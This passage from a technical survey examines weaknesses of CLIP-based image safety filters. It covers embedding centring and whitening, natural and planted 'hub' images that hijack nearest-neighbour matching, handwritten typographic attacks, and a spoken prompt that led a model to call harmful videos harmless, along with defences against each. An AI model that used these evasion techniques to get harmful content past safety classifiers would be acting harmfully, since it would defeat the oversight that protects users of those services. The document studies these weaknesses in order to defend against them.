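The term m·t is the concept's average score across the reference images. The term x·n is the image's average score across the reference texts, so subtracting it addresses the bias that Goodge and colleagues found. The last term is the same for every pair.

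Centring leaves the spreads unequal. In the worked example, applying only the concept's own correction moves the averages from 0.22 and 0.16 to 0, but the standard deviations remain 0.02 and 0.03. A shared threshold of 0.05 would then flag 0.6% of harmless images for A and 4.8% for B, so B would now produce most of the false alarms.

Centring also requires a set of data to average. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) takes its text average from the 13,000 most frequent words in a set of captions, and its image average from the dataset under study. The operator of a public service has no such fixed dataset. If uploads shift so that their average moves by half a typical r, the formula for the shared mean shows that the average similarity between unrelated images, after centring on the old average, rises from 0 to 0.5²/(0.5² + 1) = 0.2.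 Any threshold on similarity between images is then too low by a similar amount.

### Whitening

Whitening also corrects for unequal and correlated dimensions. It subtracts the average, rotates the embeddings so that their dimensions no longer vary together, and divides each dimension by its standard deviation. If two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 3 and 1, a point at (3, 1) from the average moves to (1, 1), because it lies one standard deviation out in each. With Σ as the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together, the whitened embedding is

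y = W(x − m), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025) applied whitening to CLIP in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*. Similarities between photos averaged about 0.5 in the original space. After whitening, they clustered around 0, more tightly than after centring alone. In the seven text models, whitening reduced the average similarity to between 0.001 and 0.040, even for GPT-2.

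Whitening gives a dimension with little variation as much weight as one with a lot. This helps if the low-variation dimensions contain a useful distinction, such as real guns versus toys, but it also magnifies any noise in them. Whitening also requires an estimate of the covariance matrix, which takes plenty of data. Betser and colleagues used 5,000 photos and embeddings of 768 numbers, whose covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries.

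The result depends on the reference collection. The researchers scored how typical each photo in one captioned collection was, first with a whitening matrix from the same collection and then with one from another, broadly similar collection. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.69. The general statistics transferred well, but many individual photos must have changed rank, which matters because a threshold is applied to each photo individually.

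A builder who compares images with texts must also choose which W to use, because the condition on W fixes it only up to a rotation. The choice doesn't affect the similarity between two images, which is the same for any valid W. But Betser and colleagues whiten images and texts separately, so the first whitened dimension of images need not correspond to the first whitened dimension of texts, and the two separate rotations can change the angle between an image and a text. Whitened image–text scores can therefore be arbitrary in much the way that Steck and colleagues describe, even though CLIP's original scores are not, so whitening is safer for a bank of images than for a list of written concepts.

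### A harmless reference

The operator can also compare each input with something harmless, as Espresso does by pairing "violence" with "peaceful". Bendou and colleagues automated the choice of reference by asking a language model for ten things that people might visually confuse with the target concept. They averaged the embeddings of these ten things to get the reference, and classified an image as the target concept if it was closer to the concept than to the reference.

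They measured performance with the F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses targets or raises false alarms, and averaged it over targets and non-targets on a scale from 0 to 100. The reference alone scored 66, well below the 79 of a single fixed threshold. Like Espresso, a filter that uses only the reference also classifies images unrelated to either side. Averaging the two thresholds raised the score to just under 80, so most of the benefit came from requiring some absolute closeness to the concept.

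Goodge and colleagues' correction instead uses a general reference set of 1,850 labels. It finds the ten that best match an image and adjusts the image's score if it matches them more strongly than normal images do. On CIFAR-100, with 20 normal classes, this raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.894. The 0.826 result already included standardisation for each class, which suggests that correcting for concepts is not enough when images also have their own biases.

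Both methods depend on a reference that suits the inputs. Labels for animals and household objects may have little to do with a medical scan or a screenshot of a game, so the correction for such images may be wrong. As with Espresso, an uploader could also add harmless objects that resemble the reference.

### When rare content looks abnormal

A threshold can flag a small group's harmless images much more often than other harmless images, even when the overall false positive rate looks acceptable. Suppose that sellers of kitchen knives supply 2% of harmless uploads and that their images average 0.26 for concept A, with the usual standard deviation of 0.02. The threshold of 0.267 flags about 37% of their images but 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate rises only to 1.7%, so the operator may not notice the problem unless the calibration set includes enough of these images to measure their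 false positive rate separately.

The problem is more direct when a detector treats distance from the average as a sign of abnormality. Betser and colleagues estimate how likely an image is from the length of its whitened embedding, treating images with longer embeddings as less likely. In their tests, drawings, graffiti and video-game versions of everyday objects tended to have longer embeddings than ordinary photos. A threshold on length would flag many such images even when they are harmless.

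Yu and colleagues' mixture of clusters addresses this. After whitening, they rescale the embeddings to length 1 and estimate the density at an embedding u as

p(u) = Σₖ πₖ C(κₖ) exp(κₖ μₖ·u)

Each cluster k has a centre μₖ, a tightness κₖ and a share πₖ of the data. The factor C(κₖ) makes the cluster's probabilities add up to 1. With 500 clusters, the model can represent rare subjects as well as common ones.

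The mixture's scores distinguished rare captions from common ones with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.78 for whitened length. The ideal is 0.5, which means that rarity has no effect on the score. The researchers also tested whether each method could recognise images from unfamiliar categories. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, whitened length wrongly accepted 68% of the unfamiliar ones and the mixture 48%. When the ordinary images were all of rare subjects, whitened length wrongly accepted 75% and the mixture 33%.

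These results may overstate how well the mixture works, because the researchers used the same collection to fit the clusters and to compare common with rare content. With about 5,000 items and 500 clusters, each cluster covers about ten items on average, so even an unusual subject could get its own cluster. A harmless subject that first appears after the fitting has no cluster, so the mixture can misclassify it as abnormal, just as a single average would.

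## Using nearest neighbours: hubs, natural and planted

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the problems of a single average because its bank of stored examples can include rare subjects. But it relies on close neighbours being alike, and in a high-dimensional space a few stored items, called hubs, can be among the closest to thousands of inputs they don't resemble. Some hubs occur naturally, and attackers can plant others.

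### Counting neighbours

Most research on hubs concerns search engines, which return the k stored items closest to a query. In a detector, the queries are the uploads and the stored items are the bank. The usual measure, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, call the k-occurrence, is a simple count:

N_k(x) = number of queries that have item x among their k nearest neighbours

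Every query has k neighbours, so the average number of times a stored item appears as a neighbour is k times the number of queries, divided by the number of stored items. With 25,000 captions as queries, 5,000 photos as stored items and k = 1, the average is 5. A hub appears far more often than average, and an anti-hub appears never or almost never.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, ran this search on MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photos. The photo returned most often was the top result for 102 captions, about 20 times the average. Each photo has five captions of its own, so at least 97 of those results were wrong. Lin and colleagues looked at the 15 photos nearest to each caption in CLIP's space. A few photos appeared extremely often, mostly for captions that didn't fit them, and many hardly ever appeared.

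Skewness summarises such a pattern in one number, which is 0 when the counts are symmetrical around the average and large when a few items have very high counts. *Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) measured a skewness of 2.71 for CLIP on MS COCO and 0.55 for another image–text model, Oscar. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) found strong hubness in text-to-video search with four models and on five datasets.

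*GICDM* (2026) reports hubness even when images are compared only with other images, in every image encoder it examined. DINOv2, which the MONET team used to look for unsafe images near known ones, was the least affected. Even with DINOv2, the 1% of ImageNet photos that appeared most often among other photos' five nearest neighbours did so over four times as often as average. Without hubness, they would have appeared about twice as often as average. Another 10% never appeared. A harmful example like those would still match a near-copy of itself, but it would add little else to a bank.

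### Why central points become hubs

Let μ be the average of the queries and V their average squared distance from μ. The average squared distance from a stored item x to a query q is then

E‖x − q‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + V

V is the same for every stored item, so the item nearest to μ is, on average, the closest to the queries. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this and extend it to two modalities, where they state that a photo closer to the average photo is also closer to texts. But a photo's average closeness to texts depends on its distance to the average text, so their claim doesn't hold for every pair of photos. It does hold if the modality gap is perpendicular to the spread of the photos, as Chowers and colleagues' theory of the gap predicts.

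Let c be the average cosine similarity between pairs of queries. Scale each query embedding to length 1 and take the mean as the centre. The centre's squared length is the average of all the dot products between queries, which is c. The queries' average similarity to the centre is therefore √c, which is larger than c because c is below 1. In CLIP, two texts have an average similarity of 0.51, so the centre has an average similarity of 0.71 to all texts.

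In high dimensions, the centre of a cloud of points is close to most of them, but almost none lie near it. Two independent points from the same cloud are typically about √2 times as far from each other as from the centre. In a plane, distances vary so much that most points still have some neighbour closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, distances vary much less and the points lie in a shell, which is why Levi and Gilboa found no photo near CLIP's average. Natural hubs are the items somewhat closer to the centre than the rest. An item that an attacker places at the centre is closer to most points than any natural item is.

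In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove that if embeddings follow a normal distribution and vary along enough dimensions, their centre is very likely to be closer to a given item than any other stored item is. They calculated that real text embeddings vary along enough dimensions even for a database of a million items. But when they measured 100,000 real embeddings, the centre was the nearest neighbour for only 39% to 66% of them. This is probably because real embeddings aren't normally distributed but form clusters, and items in a cluster are close to each other. When the researchers divided the data into clusters of about 100 items, the centre of an item's own cluster was its nearest neighbour in more than 84% of cases.

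### What a hub does to a detector

The published tests of hubs use search engines and question-answering systems, not safety filters, so the effect of hubs on a detector has to be inferred from how the detector uses neighbours.

Suppose a service compares 100,000 uploads a day with a bank of 10,000 examples and gives each upload the label of its nearest example. Each example is the nearest to ten uploads on average. A hub that is nearest 20 times as often, like the photo with 102 captions, determines the labels of 200. If the hub is a harmful example, nearly all of those 200 uploads are likely to be false alarms. If it is a harmless example, the service misses every harmful upload that the hub is nearest to, even when a true match is only slightly farther away.

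Natural hubs may be hard to avoid. According to Levi and Gilboa, CLIP places common scenes near the average embedding, so a photo of a weapon on an ordinary kitchen table could match many harmless kitchen photos. Voting among the five nearest examples limits a hub's effect, because a single hub can then change the score by at most 0.2.

Some systems compare each upload with a bank of only harmful examples and flag it if its highest similarity passes a threshold. A hub in such a bank causes false alarms but can't directly hide a harmful upload. If the operator responds by raising the threshold, though, true matches with the other examples may no longer reach it. An attacker might therefore try to hide harmful uploads by adding a hub to the bank.

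### Planting a hub

Zhang and colleagues showed that a planted hub can be much stronger than a natural one. They took an ordinary image and added a perturbation that moved its embedding towards the average of a sample of queries. The image still showed the attacker's chosen content. After they added one such image to the 5,000 photos, it was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The correct photo came first for 11% of captions, down from 48%.

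The planted image's closeness to the centre of the captions explains the result. The test used ImageBind, an encoder that handles six types of input. Pairs of its text embeddings have an average similarity of 0.219, so the formula predicts an average similarity of 0.47 between the captions and their centre, and the researchers measured 0.454. The planted image had an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions, while photos and their own captions averaged only 0.311, so the planted image was usually the better match.

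The attacker needed a copy of the encoder and 100 typical captions, 0.4% of the total, but no knowledge of the stored photos. The captions had to resemble real queries. The planted image was the top result for 36% of the captions when the attacker used a sample from a video collection, and for 5% when the attacker used a sample of bird descriptions.

The attack transferred well only between related encoders. Each time, the researchers prepared the image on three encoders and tested it on a fourth. The image was the top result for about 76% of captions on ImageBind and on the version of CLIP whose image encoder ImageBind shares, but for 0.2% or less on the two unrelated encoders. This gives filters limited protection, because so many use CLIP that an attacker can often guess the encoder. The researchers also attacked the database company Pinecone's demonstration image search, which uses a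 private variant of CLIP. The planted image was among the top five results for 32% of queries.

That demonstration compared images with images, as an image bank does, and the attack works less well on such searches. In a test with 200 stored bird photos, one version of CLIP returned the planted image first for 4% of queries but among the top five for 61%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modality gap makes a real neighbour harder to beat in these searches. A five-neighbour vote could still fail if the attacker planted several copies. A single copy ranked third or higher for 35% of queries, and in those cases three near-copies would fill three of the five places.

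An attacker can also aim a hub at one subject. When Zhang and colleagues aimed an image at a cluster of related captions, it was the top result for every caption in the cluster but for only 8.6% of captions overall. This may be the most serious kind of hub for a safety filter. A harmless example aimed at photos of weapons could become a neighbour of nearly every weapon photo but not of most other uploads, so an operator who watched only the overall flagging rate might not notice.

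An attacker who can insert embeddings directly doesn't need a perturbed image. Li and colleagues placed vectors near the centres of clusters in several text databases, using only the stored embeddings and not the queries. The planted vectors made up 1% of each database and, with exact search, appeared in the top ten results for 77% to 99.85% of queries. In a single test with images and text, the figure was 35%. Someone who shares a ready-made embedding collection online could mount this attack on anyone who imports it.

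### Normalising against a bank of queries

Search engineers reduce natural hubs by correcting each stored item's score for how well it matches queries in general. Bogolin and colleagues call this querybank normalisation. The operator stores a set of typical queries b₁, b₂ and so on, and measures every item's similarity to them. One common correction, the inverted softmax, divides an item's score by its total score across the bank. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, show that it ranks items in the same order as a subtraction:

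adjusted score = s(q, x) − τ log Σᵢ exp(s(bᵢ, x)/τ)

Here s is the cosine similarity and τ is a temperature, as in CLIP's loss. Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.32 to a hub and 0.30 to the right item. The hub's similarities to three typical queries are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30, while the right item's are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12. With τ at 0.05, the method subtracts 0.36 from the hub's score and 0.18 from the right item's. The adjusted scores are −0.04 and 0.12, so the right item now ranks first.

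Several related methods differ in what they compare:

- Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, subtracts the item's average similarity to its closest queries and the query's average similarity to its closest items.
- Globally corrected retrieval asks how highly the query ranks among all queries from the item's side.
- Bogolin and colleagues' own variant applies the correction only when the top result is an item that the stored queries also retrieve. They added this condition because a bank that covers the collection poorly can make results worse than no correction.
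- Wang and colleagues add a second bank, made up of the same kind of material as the stored items.

These methods reduce natural hubs. On MS COCO, the inverted softmax lowered CLIP's skewness from 2.71 to 0.90, and the version with two banks lowered it to 0.42. The share of captions for which the correct photo ranked first rose from 30.3% to 35.2% with the inverted softmax and 37.9% with the two-bank version. The methods brought no real improvement on Flickr30k, another photo collection.

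The operator of a safety filter would need to choose its bank of queries carefully. Pan and colleagues prove that the inverted softmax gives every item the same total probability of retrieval. That is a reasonable aim for a search engine, but in a safety filter, examples of common abuse ought to match more uploads than examples of rare abuse. The operator could avoid penalising examples of common abuse by using only harmless uploads as the queries for harmful examples, so that the correction measures closeness to harmless material. For harmless examples, the queries would be known harmful images. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

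Against planted hubs, normalisation works only if the hub attracts queries of every kind. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a planted image was the top result for the captions it targeted:

| Target of the planted image | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| A cluster of related captions | 100% | 95.3% |

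A hub aimed at one subject is close to only a few of the stored queries, so its correction is small. Protecting against general hubs also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to repeat the calculation whenever the collection changes. With a version that needs less computation, the planted image was still among the top ten results for 45% of captions.

Another approach changes the embeddings. Centring brings c close to 0, so the centre of the whole collection is no longer close to everything. In Li and colleagues' tests, centring cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten results from 80–94% to 2–12%. But in an unattacked database, it kept only 59–77% of the original top-ten results. Some of the lost results may have been natural hubs, so this loss probably overstates the damage. Two other methods suppressed the attack about as well or better in most tests but replaced nearly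 all of the original results. A fourth, which rescales each dimension, kept most of the original results but left most of the planted vectors in place.

Narrowing the modality gap too far can also turn some entries in a list of written concepts into hubs. Sato and colleagues call this "prediction-level hubness". Moderate corrections, however, often spread predictions more evenly.

### Scanning the bank and screening new entries

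An operator can also look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source scanner from Cisco that runs thousands of sample queries and looks for items retrieved far more often than the median item. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item come from many unrelated clusters, as they do for a general hub, and whether several stored items are near-duplicates.

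The team planted ten general hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images with CLIP embeddings. The scanner's ten most suspicious items included nine of the planted hubs, and its top 20 included all ten. Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. In a test with ten of these and 15 harmless general hubs, the harmless hubs filled the top places, and none of the targeted hubs ranked in the top ten. The targeted hubs still ranked far above ordinary items, with an AUROC of 0.995. When the researchers used only queries about the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten.

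To gauge false alarms, they scanned a million ordinary web passages. Only 0.1% scored above 5.0 and none of the flagged passages reached 10, while planted hubs had scored 13 to 17. The planted hubs came from other, much smaller collections, which makes this separation less certain. Planted items are also harder to detect when they are common. When they made up 10% of a collection, AUROC averaged 0.92 but was 0.76 for a collection of computer code. With CLIP embeddings of photos, it stayed at 0.96 or higher even when 30% of items were planted.

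Li and colleagues tested a simpler scan. It finds the nearest neighbours of sampled items and removes any item that appears among them more than twice as often as the median. On two text collections, the scan cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten results to about 1%. On a third, the share fell only from 83% to 32%. They suspect that this collection's many natural hubs made the planted ones harder to distinguish.

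A hub planted between periodic scans stays active until the next one. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead test each text document before it enters the database. They keep a set of test queries and calculate the share that would have the new document among their ten nearest. In a collection of 100,000 documents, they held a document for review if it entered the top ten for more than about four of 5,571 test queries.

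This check caught every general hub and, at its main setting, every hub aimed at one subject, while holding back about 1% of ordinary documents. It also held back 86% of natural hubs, because the count doesn't separate them from planted ones. This is a drawback for a search engine, where a page that matches many queries may be useful, but it matters less in a safety bank, where an example that matches everything is a problem whether it is natural or planted.

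The check was weaker in three situations. With one of five encoders, it caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a subject. When the attacker had to produce actual text rather than an ideal vector, the check caught 91% on average and 79% in the worst run. It could also miss an effective hub in a narrow subject that had only 50 queries and was unlike the rest of the collection.

Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from checking each subject separately, whereas Habler and colleagues needed to. The two results are compatible. In most of the encoders Pathak and Sharma tested, each subject's centre pointed in much the same direction as the whole collection's centre, so a hub for one subject also attracted other queries. The exception was the narrow, isolated subject. Harmful material may well be such a subject in a service's uploads, because it is rare and unlike the rest. A test set drawn at random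 from uploads could contain almost none of it, so a safety bank should have separate test images for each type of harm.

### Who may add to a bank, and what to check

These results are a strong reason to let only trained reviewers add examples. User reports and successful appeals can supply useful candidates, but storing them automatically lets outsiders plant hubs among the harmful or harmless examples. The same concern applies to detectors that update their own memory during use, as JailDAM does. Reviewers can't rely on looking at the image, because a planted hub may look ordinary and be correctly labelled.

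Before an example enters the bank, the operator can check several things:

- The operator's own encoder should compute the embedding from the original file. This stops vectors that don't correspond to any image, though not images with a perturbation. Where the law or a supplier's policy prevents sharing the files, the operator has to trust the supplier.
- A harmful example should rarely be a neighbour of harmless test uploads. A harmless example should rarely be a neighbour of known harmful images, counted separately for each type of harm.
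- An unrelated second encoder should give a similar count. Planted hubs transferred poorly between unrelated encoders, so a large difference is a warning sign, although an attacker who knows both encoders could prepare an image for both.
- Near-copies should count as one example in a vote, and so should a batch of examples from a single outside source.

The operator should also record each example's source, so that they can remove everything from a source that turns out to be hostile. After changing the encoder, the operator needs to recheck the whole bank, because an example that was ordinary in the old space may be a hub in the new one.

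## Handling writing inside pictures

An attacker may be able to move a single picture's embedding with just a pen, whereas planting a hub usually requires a copy of the encoder or a good guess at it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, stuck false handwritten labels on household objects and found that CLIP often classified an object as the thing named on its label. They called this a typographic attack. Anyone who can write on an object, or on a photo of it, can attempt one without knowing how the model works.

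The researchers linked the effect to units in the image encoder that respond to both pictures and words. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes one unit that responded to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured the attack by printing a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ordinary photos. "Trash" made CLIP classify 95% of them as waste containers, although the lettering covered less than 8% of the pixels. "Meow" made it classify 47% as Siamese cats, so the word doesn't have to name the target. The researchers had picked these words because they worked, so a random word would probably have a lower success rate.

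### Why captioned images teach an encoder to read

CLIP learned to read as a side effect of its training, because captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion images from LAION-2B, a dataset used to train many open versions of CLIP. About 55% of the images contained writing, and in roughly 60% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words.

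The contrastive loss rewards any clue that distinguishes the right caption from the others in the batch. Hardly any other caption will contain the title printed on a book cover, so an encoder can match the cover to its caption by the title alone, without using the rest of the picture. When Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on pairs of this kind, the models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to recognise objects.

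The researchers also erased the writing from images and measured how similar the images still were to their captions. The average similarity was 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they erased random areas instead. LAION's builders had kept only pairs that scored at least 0.28 with OpenAI's CLIP, so they were more likely to keep pictures with the caption written in them, and models trained on LAION learned from that selection.

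### The SCAM benchmark

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of typographic attacks. Nine people took 1,162 photos of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The photos cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. The researchers made a second version of each photo with the writing covered and a third with the word added digitally. They then had 99 image–text encoders choose between two labels, the object and the written word, by cosine similarity, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

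The handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the digital ones by 36. The results for individual encoders varied widely:

| Encoder | Training data | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large, 14-pixel patches | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% |
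| SigLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | Google's WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |

OpenAI's original models did much worse than the others at every size, and the one in the table chose the written word more often than the object. This matters for safety because many filters use these models. The number of parameters had no clear relationship with vulnerability. Cutting the image into smaller square patches made models more vulnerable, perhaps because smaller patches preserve the shapes of letters better. Larger sticky notes also misled the models more.

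Scores with the handwritten words varied widely with training data, from 68% to 92% across models of one design trained on ten different datasets. A model trained on one unfiltered pool of web images scored 88.7%. The score dropped to 71.2% when the training data included only the image–text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches, as would be expected from Lin and colleagues' account of such filters.

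One of Lin and colleagues' findings seems to conflict with SCAM. In their test, a LAION-trained model responded more strongly to printed words than OpenAI's model did. But they showed the words on a blank background, whereas in SCAM the word competes with an object.

Multimodal language models can partly correct for a vulnerable encoder. The LLaVA models in the study all use the same OpenAI image encoder, but accuracy with the handwritten words was 58% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 85% for the 34-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than three points. An embedding filter has no language model to make this correction.

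SCAM also shows that digitally added words are a reasonable, though somewhat pessimistic, way for builders to test their own filters. Among encoders that did well on the covered photos, about 95% of the handwritten attacks that worked also worked in digital form. About 31% of the successful digital attacks failed when handwritten.

### The attention heads that carry writing

Most of these encoders keep a vector for each patch of the image and one extra vector, the class token, which becomes the final embedding. Components called attention heads determine which patches the class token draws information from at each layer. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the heads that carry information about writing into the embedding.

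They first printed misleading words on photos and trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word stayed low through the early layers and rose sharply in the second half, until the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time.

Next, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much of each head's attention went to that area. A few heads stood out, all in the later layers. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they switched off each head's contribution to the class token and kept the change if it improved accuracy on photos with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photos fell by a full percentage point. By then they had switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model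 and 29 of 288 in the next size up. In a separate experiment, typographic attacks became more effective when these heads were made to attend more to the image patches and less effective when they were made to attend less, which is good evidence that the heads cause the vulnerability.

For the large model, the gains and costs were as follows. The last column is for a simpler defence, which finds writing with a text detector and blurs it before the encoder receives the image:

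| | Unmodified | Heads switched off | Writing blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos with a misleading word | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| Ordinary photos | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Recognising a written word from a short list | 65.8% | 35.5% | not tested |

Across five models, switching off the heads raised accuracy on the altered photos by 17 to 22 points but lowered accuracy in reading words by about 9 to 30 points. Blurring worked better in all five models, by nearly 11 points in one case, but it requires running a text detector on every image.

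Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack. They argue that one isn't feasible because attackers can't use gradients, the usual tool for optimising an attack, to choose the writing. This argument is weak because an attacker can try different words by hand and keep the ones that work. Hufe and colleagues' method also leaves the patch vectors unchanged, so it may not protect multimodal language models, which use those vectors directly.

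An earlier defence, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), instead adds a learned prefix to each class name before the text encoder processes it. This raised accuracy on real photos with misleading labels by 17.7 points and lowered it on ordinary photos by 0.64 points. In a filter, the prefix would change only the stored texts, so it would not protect a bank of stored images.

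### Finding the heads without labels

Both of these methods need photos labelled by class. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find the heads without such labels. They train a small network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. They then collect the images that activate each feature most strongly and calculate the average cosine similarity between those images.

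A feature that responds to mallards has a high average similarity because its top images look alike, while one that responds to writing has a low average because its top images may share only a watermark or a brand name. The method switches off heads whose features have unusually low averages. A second version adds words to unlabelled photos and measures how much the patches with words contribute to each feature.

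On a set of 1,000 photos with misleading words, the second version raised average accuracy across five models from 55.1% to 70.8%. In the same tests, Dyslexify reached 66.1% and Defense-Prefix 63.6%. Hufe and colleagues' own published figures for Dyslexify average 68.5% on this set, which would make the second version's advantage smaller. On the smallest set, with 110 photos, Dyslexify is slightly ahead by those figures.

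The choice of heads matters. Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of the same size for each model. On photos with added text, the average effect ranged from a 5-point loss to an 8-point gain, depending on the model, and some sets ruined accuracy on ordinary photos.

The abstract reports that performance on ordinary photos drops by no more than 1%, but the version based on image similarity lowered the largest model's performance by 3.3 points. The researchers reduced this drop to 0.4 points by switching off a head only when its output was much stronger than it usually is for images without text.

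That refinement doesn't help a filter that needs to detect written threats, because it suppresses reading mainly when there is something to read. The method also can't separate misleading words from informative ones. Tests with scrambled letters identified nearly the same heads as tests with real words, which suggests that these heads respond to the general appearance of writing. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability their method removes, and they note that it may not cover writing that looks very different from ordinary print.

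### What writing does to a harm score

In a filter with a threshold, writing can cause errors in both directions. Harmless words can lower the score of a harmful picture, and alarming words can raise the score of a harmless one. The calculation for prompt dilution shows how. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a part for the picture, with length 1, and a part for the writing, with length k, and the two are at right angles. Harmful content, whether pictured or written, has a similarity of 0.30 to the stored concept on its own, and harmless content has a similarity of 0. The scores are then

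harmful picture with harmless words: 0.30/√(1 + k²)

harmless picture with alarming words: 0.30k/√(1 + k²)

| Weight of the writing (k) | Harmful picture, harmless words | Harmless picture, alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.19, the filter classifies both pictures correctly when the writing has little weight and both incorrectly when it has a lot. When the weights are equal, the two pictures get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Real scores vary less than this because unrelated images and texts already have a positive similarity. Still, the difference of 0.029 that Lin and colleagues measured after erasing writing is large compared with the range of thresholds in the Stable Diffusion filter, 0.18 to 0.22, although their study used a different version of CLIP.

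Espresso may be more exposed, because its choice between an unacceptable and an acceptable concept resembles the choice between two labels in SCAM. Writing that suggests the acceptable concept would make Espresso more likely to accept the image.

No published study appears to have added words to harmful and harmless pictures and measured how the scores of a CLIP-based harm filter change. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) was motivated by concern about detectors of hateful content, but its experiments use only everyday categories. *Not Just Text* (2024) tested the Stable Diffusion filter on a different question, in which words in an input image steer what a generator produces and the filter checks the output. The filter caught an average of 17% of the outputs steered towards nudity and 4% of those steered towards gore, which its concept list doesn't cover.

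The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of detector:

- A household robot: Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a robot that relabels an object when its CLIP similarity to the requested item passes a threshold. A printed sticker with the item's name made the robot go after the wrong object in 68% of 59 trials. This is the closest parallel to alarming words that push a harmless picture over a threshold.
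- Skin cancer: Hufe and colleagues printed misleading diagnoses on skin images, and the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier on one melanoma test fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the heads for writing raised it to 81.4%.
- AI-generated images: *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) used added words to make multimodal models mistake real images for generated ones and the reverse. Meaningful text worked better than random text of the same length, so the effect was not just from covering part of the picture.
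- Harmful videos: *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) used speech instead of writing. A spoken sentence that told a multimodal model to answer "harmless" cut the share of harmful videos it flagged from 26% to 8%. The model also flagged fewer harmless videos, so the sentence shifted its answers in general.

A builder could get the missing evidence by adding neutral and alarming words to labelled images and counting how many scores cross the threshold in each direction.

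False alarms can occur without an attacker. Goh and colleagues describe a unit that responds to words such as "depression" and "anxiety" and to words about treatment, so a filter for self-harm could give a high score to a poster for a counselling service. Another unit responds to "terrorism" and "attack" but also to "Islam" and "Muslim", so a filter for terrorist material might flag harmless religious writing.

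### When the words are the harm

An encoder that ignored writing in pictures would avoid many of these errors, but the words may be the only harmful part of a hateful meme or a photographed threat. Such an encoder would give a handwritten death threat much the same embedding as a handwritten shopping list.

The original CLIP results suggest that reading the text in images helps a model recognise hateful memes. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports an AUROC of 0.773 on this task for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings, compared with 0.586 for one trained on embeddings from the best of 56 other models. CLIP differs from those models in other ways too, so reading may not explain the whole difference. Repeating the test with the attention heads that process writing switched off would show how much reading contributes, but none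 of the studies of these defences did so.

CLIP's ability to read writing in pictures is also a poor substitute for a text filter. *TYPO* (2026) found that a CLIP filter and Q16 both missed most generated pictures whose harm was in the writing. Language may be part of the reason, since Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic or Chinese writing activated units for the corresponding region instead, so CLIP might encode a threat in one of those languages only as a sign of where the picture came from.

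A bank of screenshots of known threats, stored as image reference points, could also match almost any plain page of text. When Goh and colleagues compared the embeddings of pictures of single words, "terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both pictures showed black letters on a white background. Subtracting the average embedding of many pictures of words would help, but the resulting similarities would still reflect the associations that CLIP learned from captions.

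### Reading the text separately

The alternative is to extract the writing with text-recognition software and score it with a separate text model. That model can use the whole sentence, including negations such as "not", and can be trained to distinguish a threat from a news headline about one. It can also cover languages that the image encoder handles poorly.

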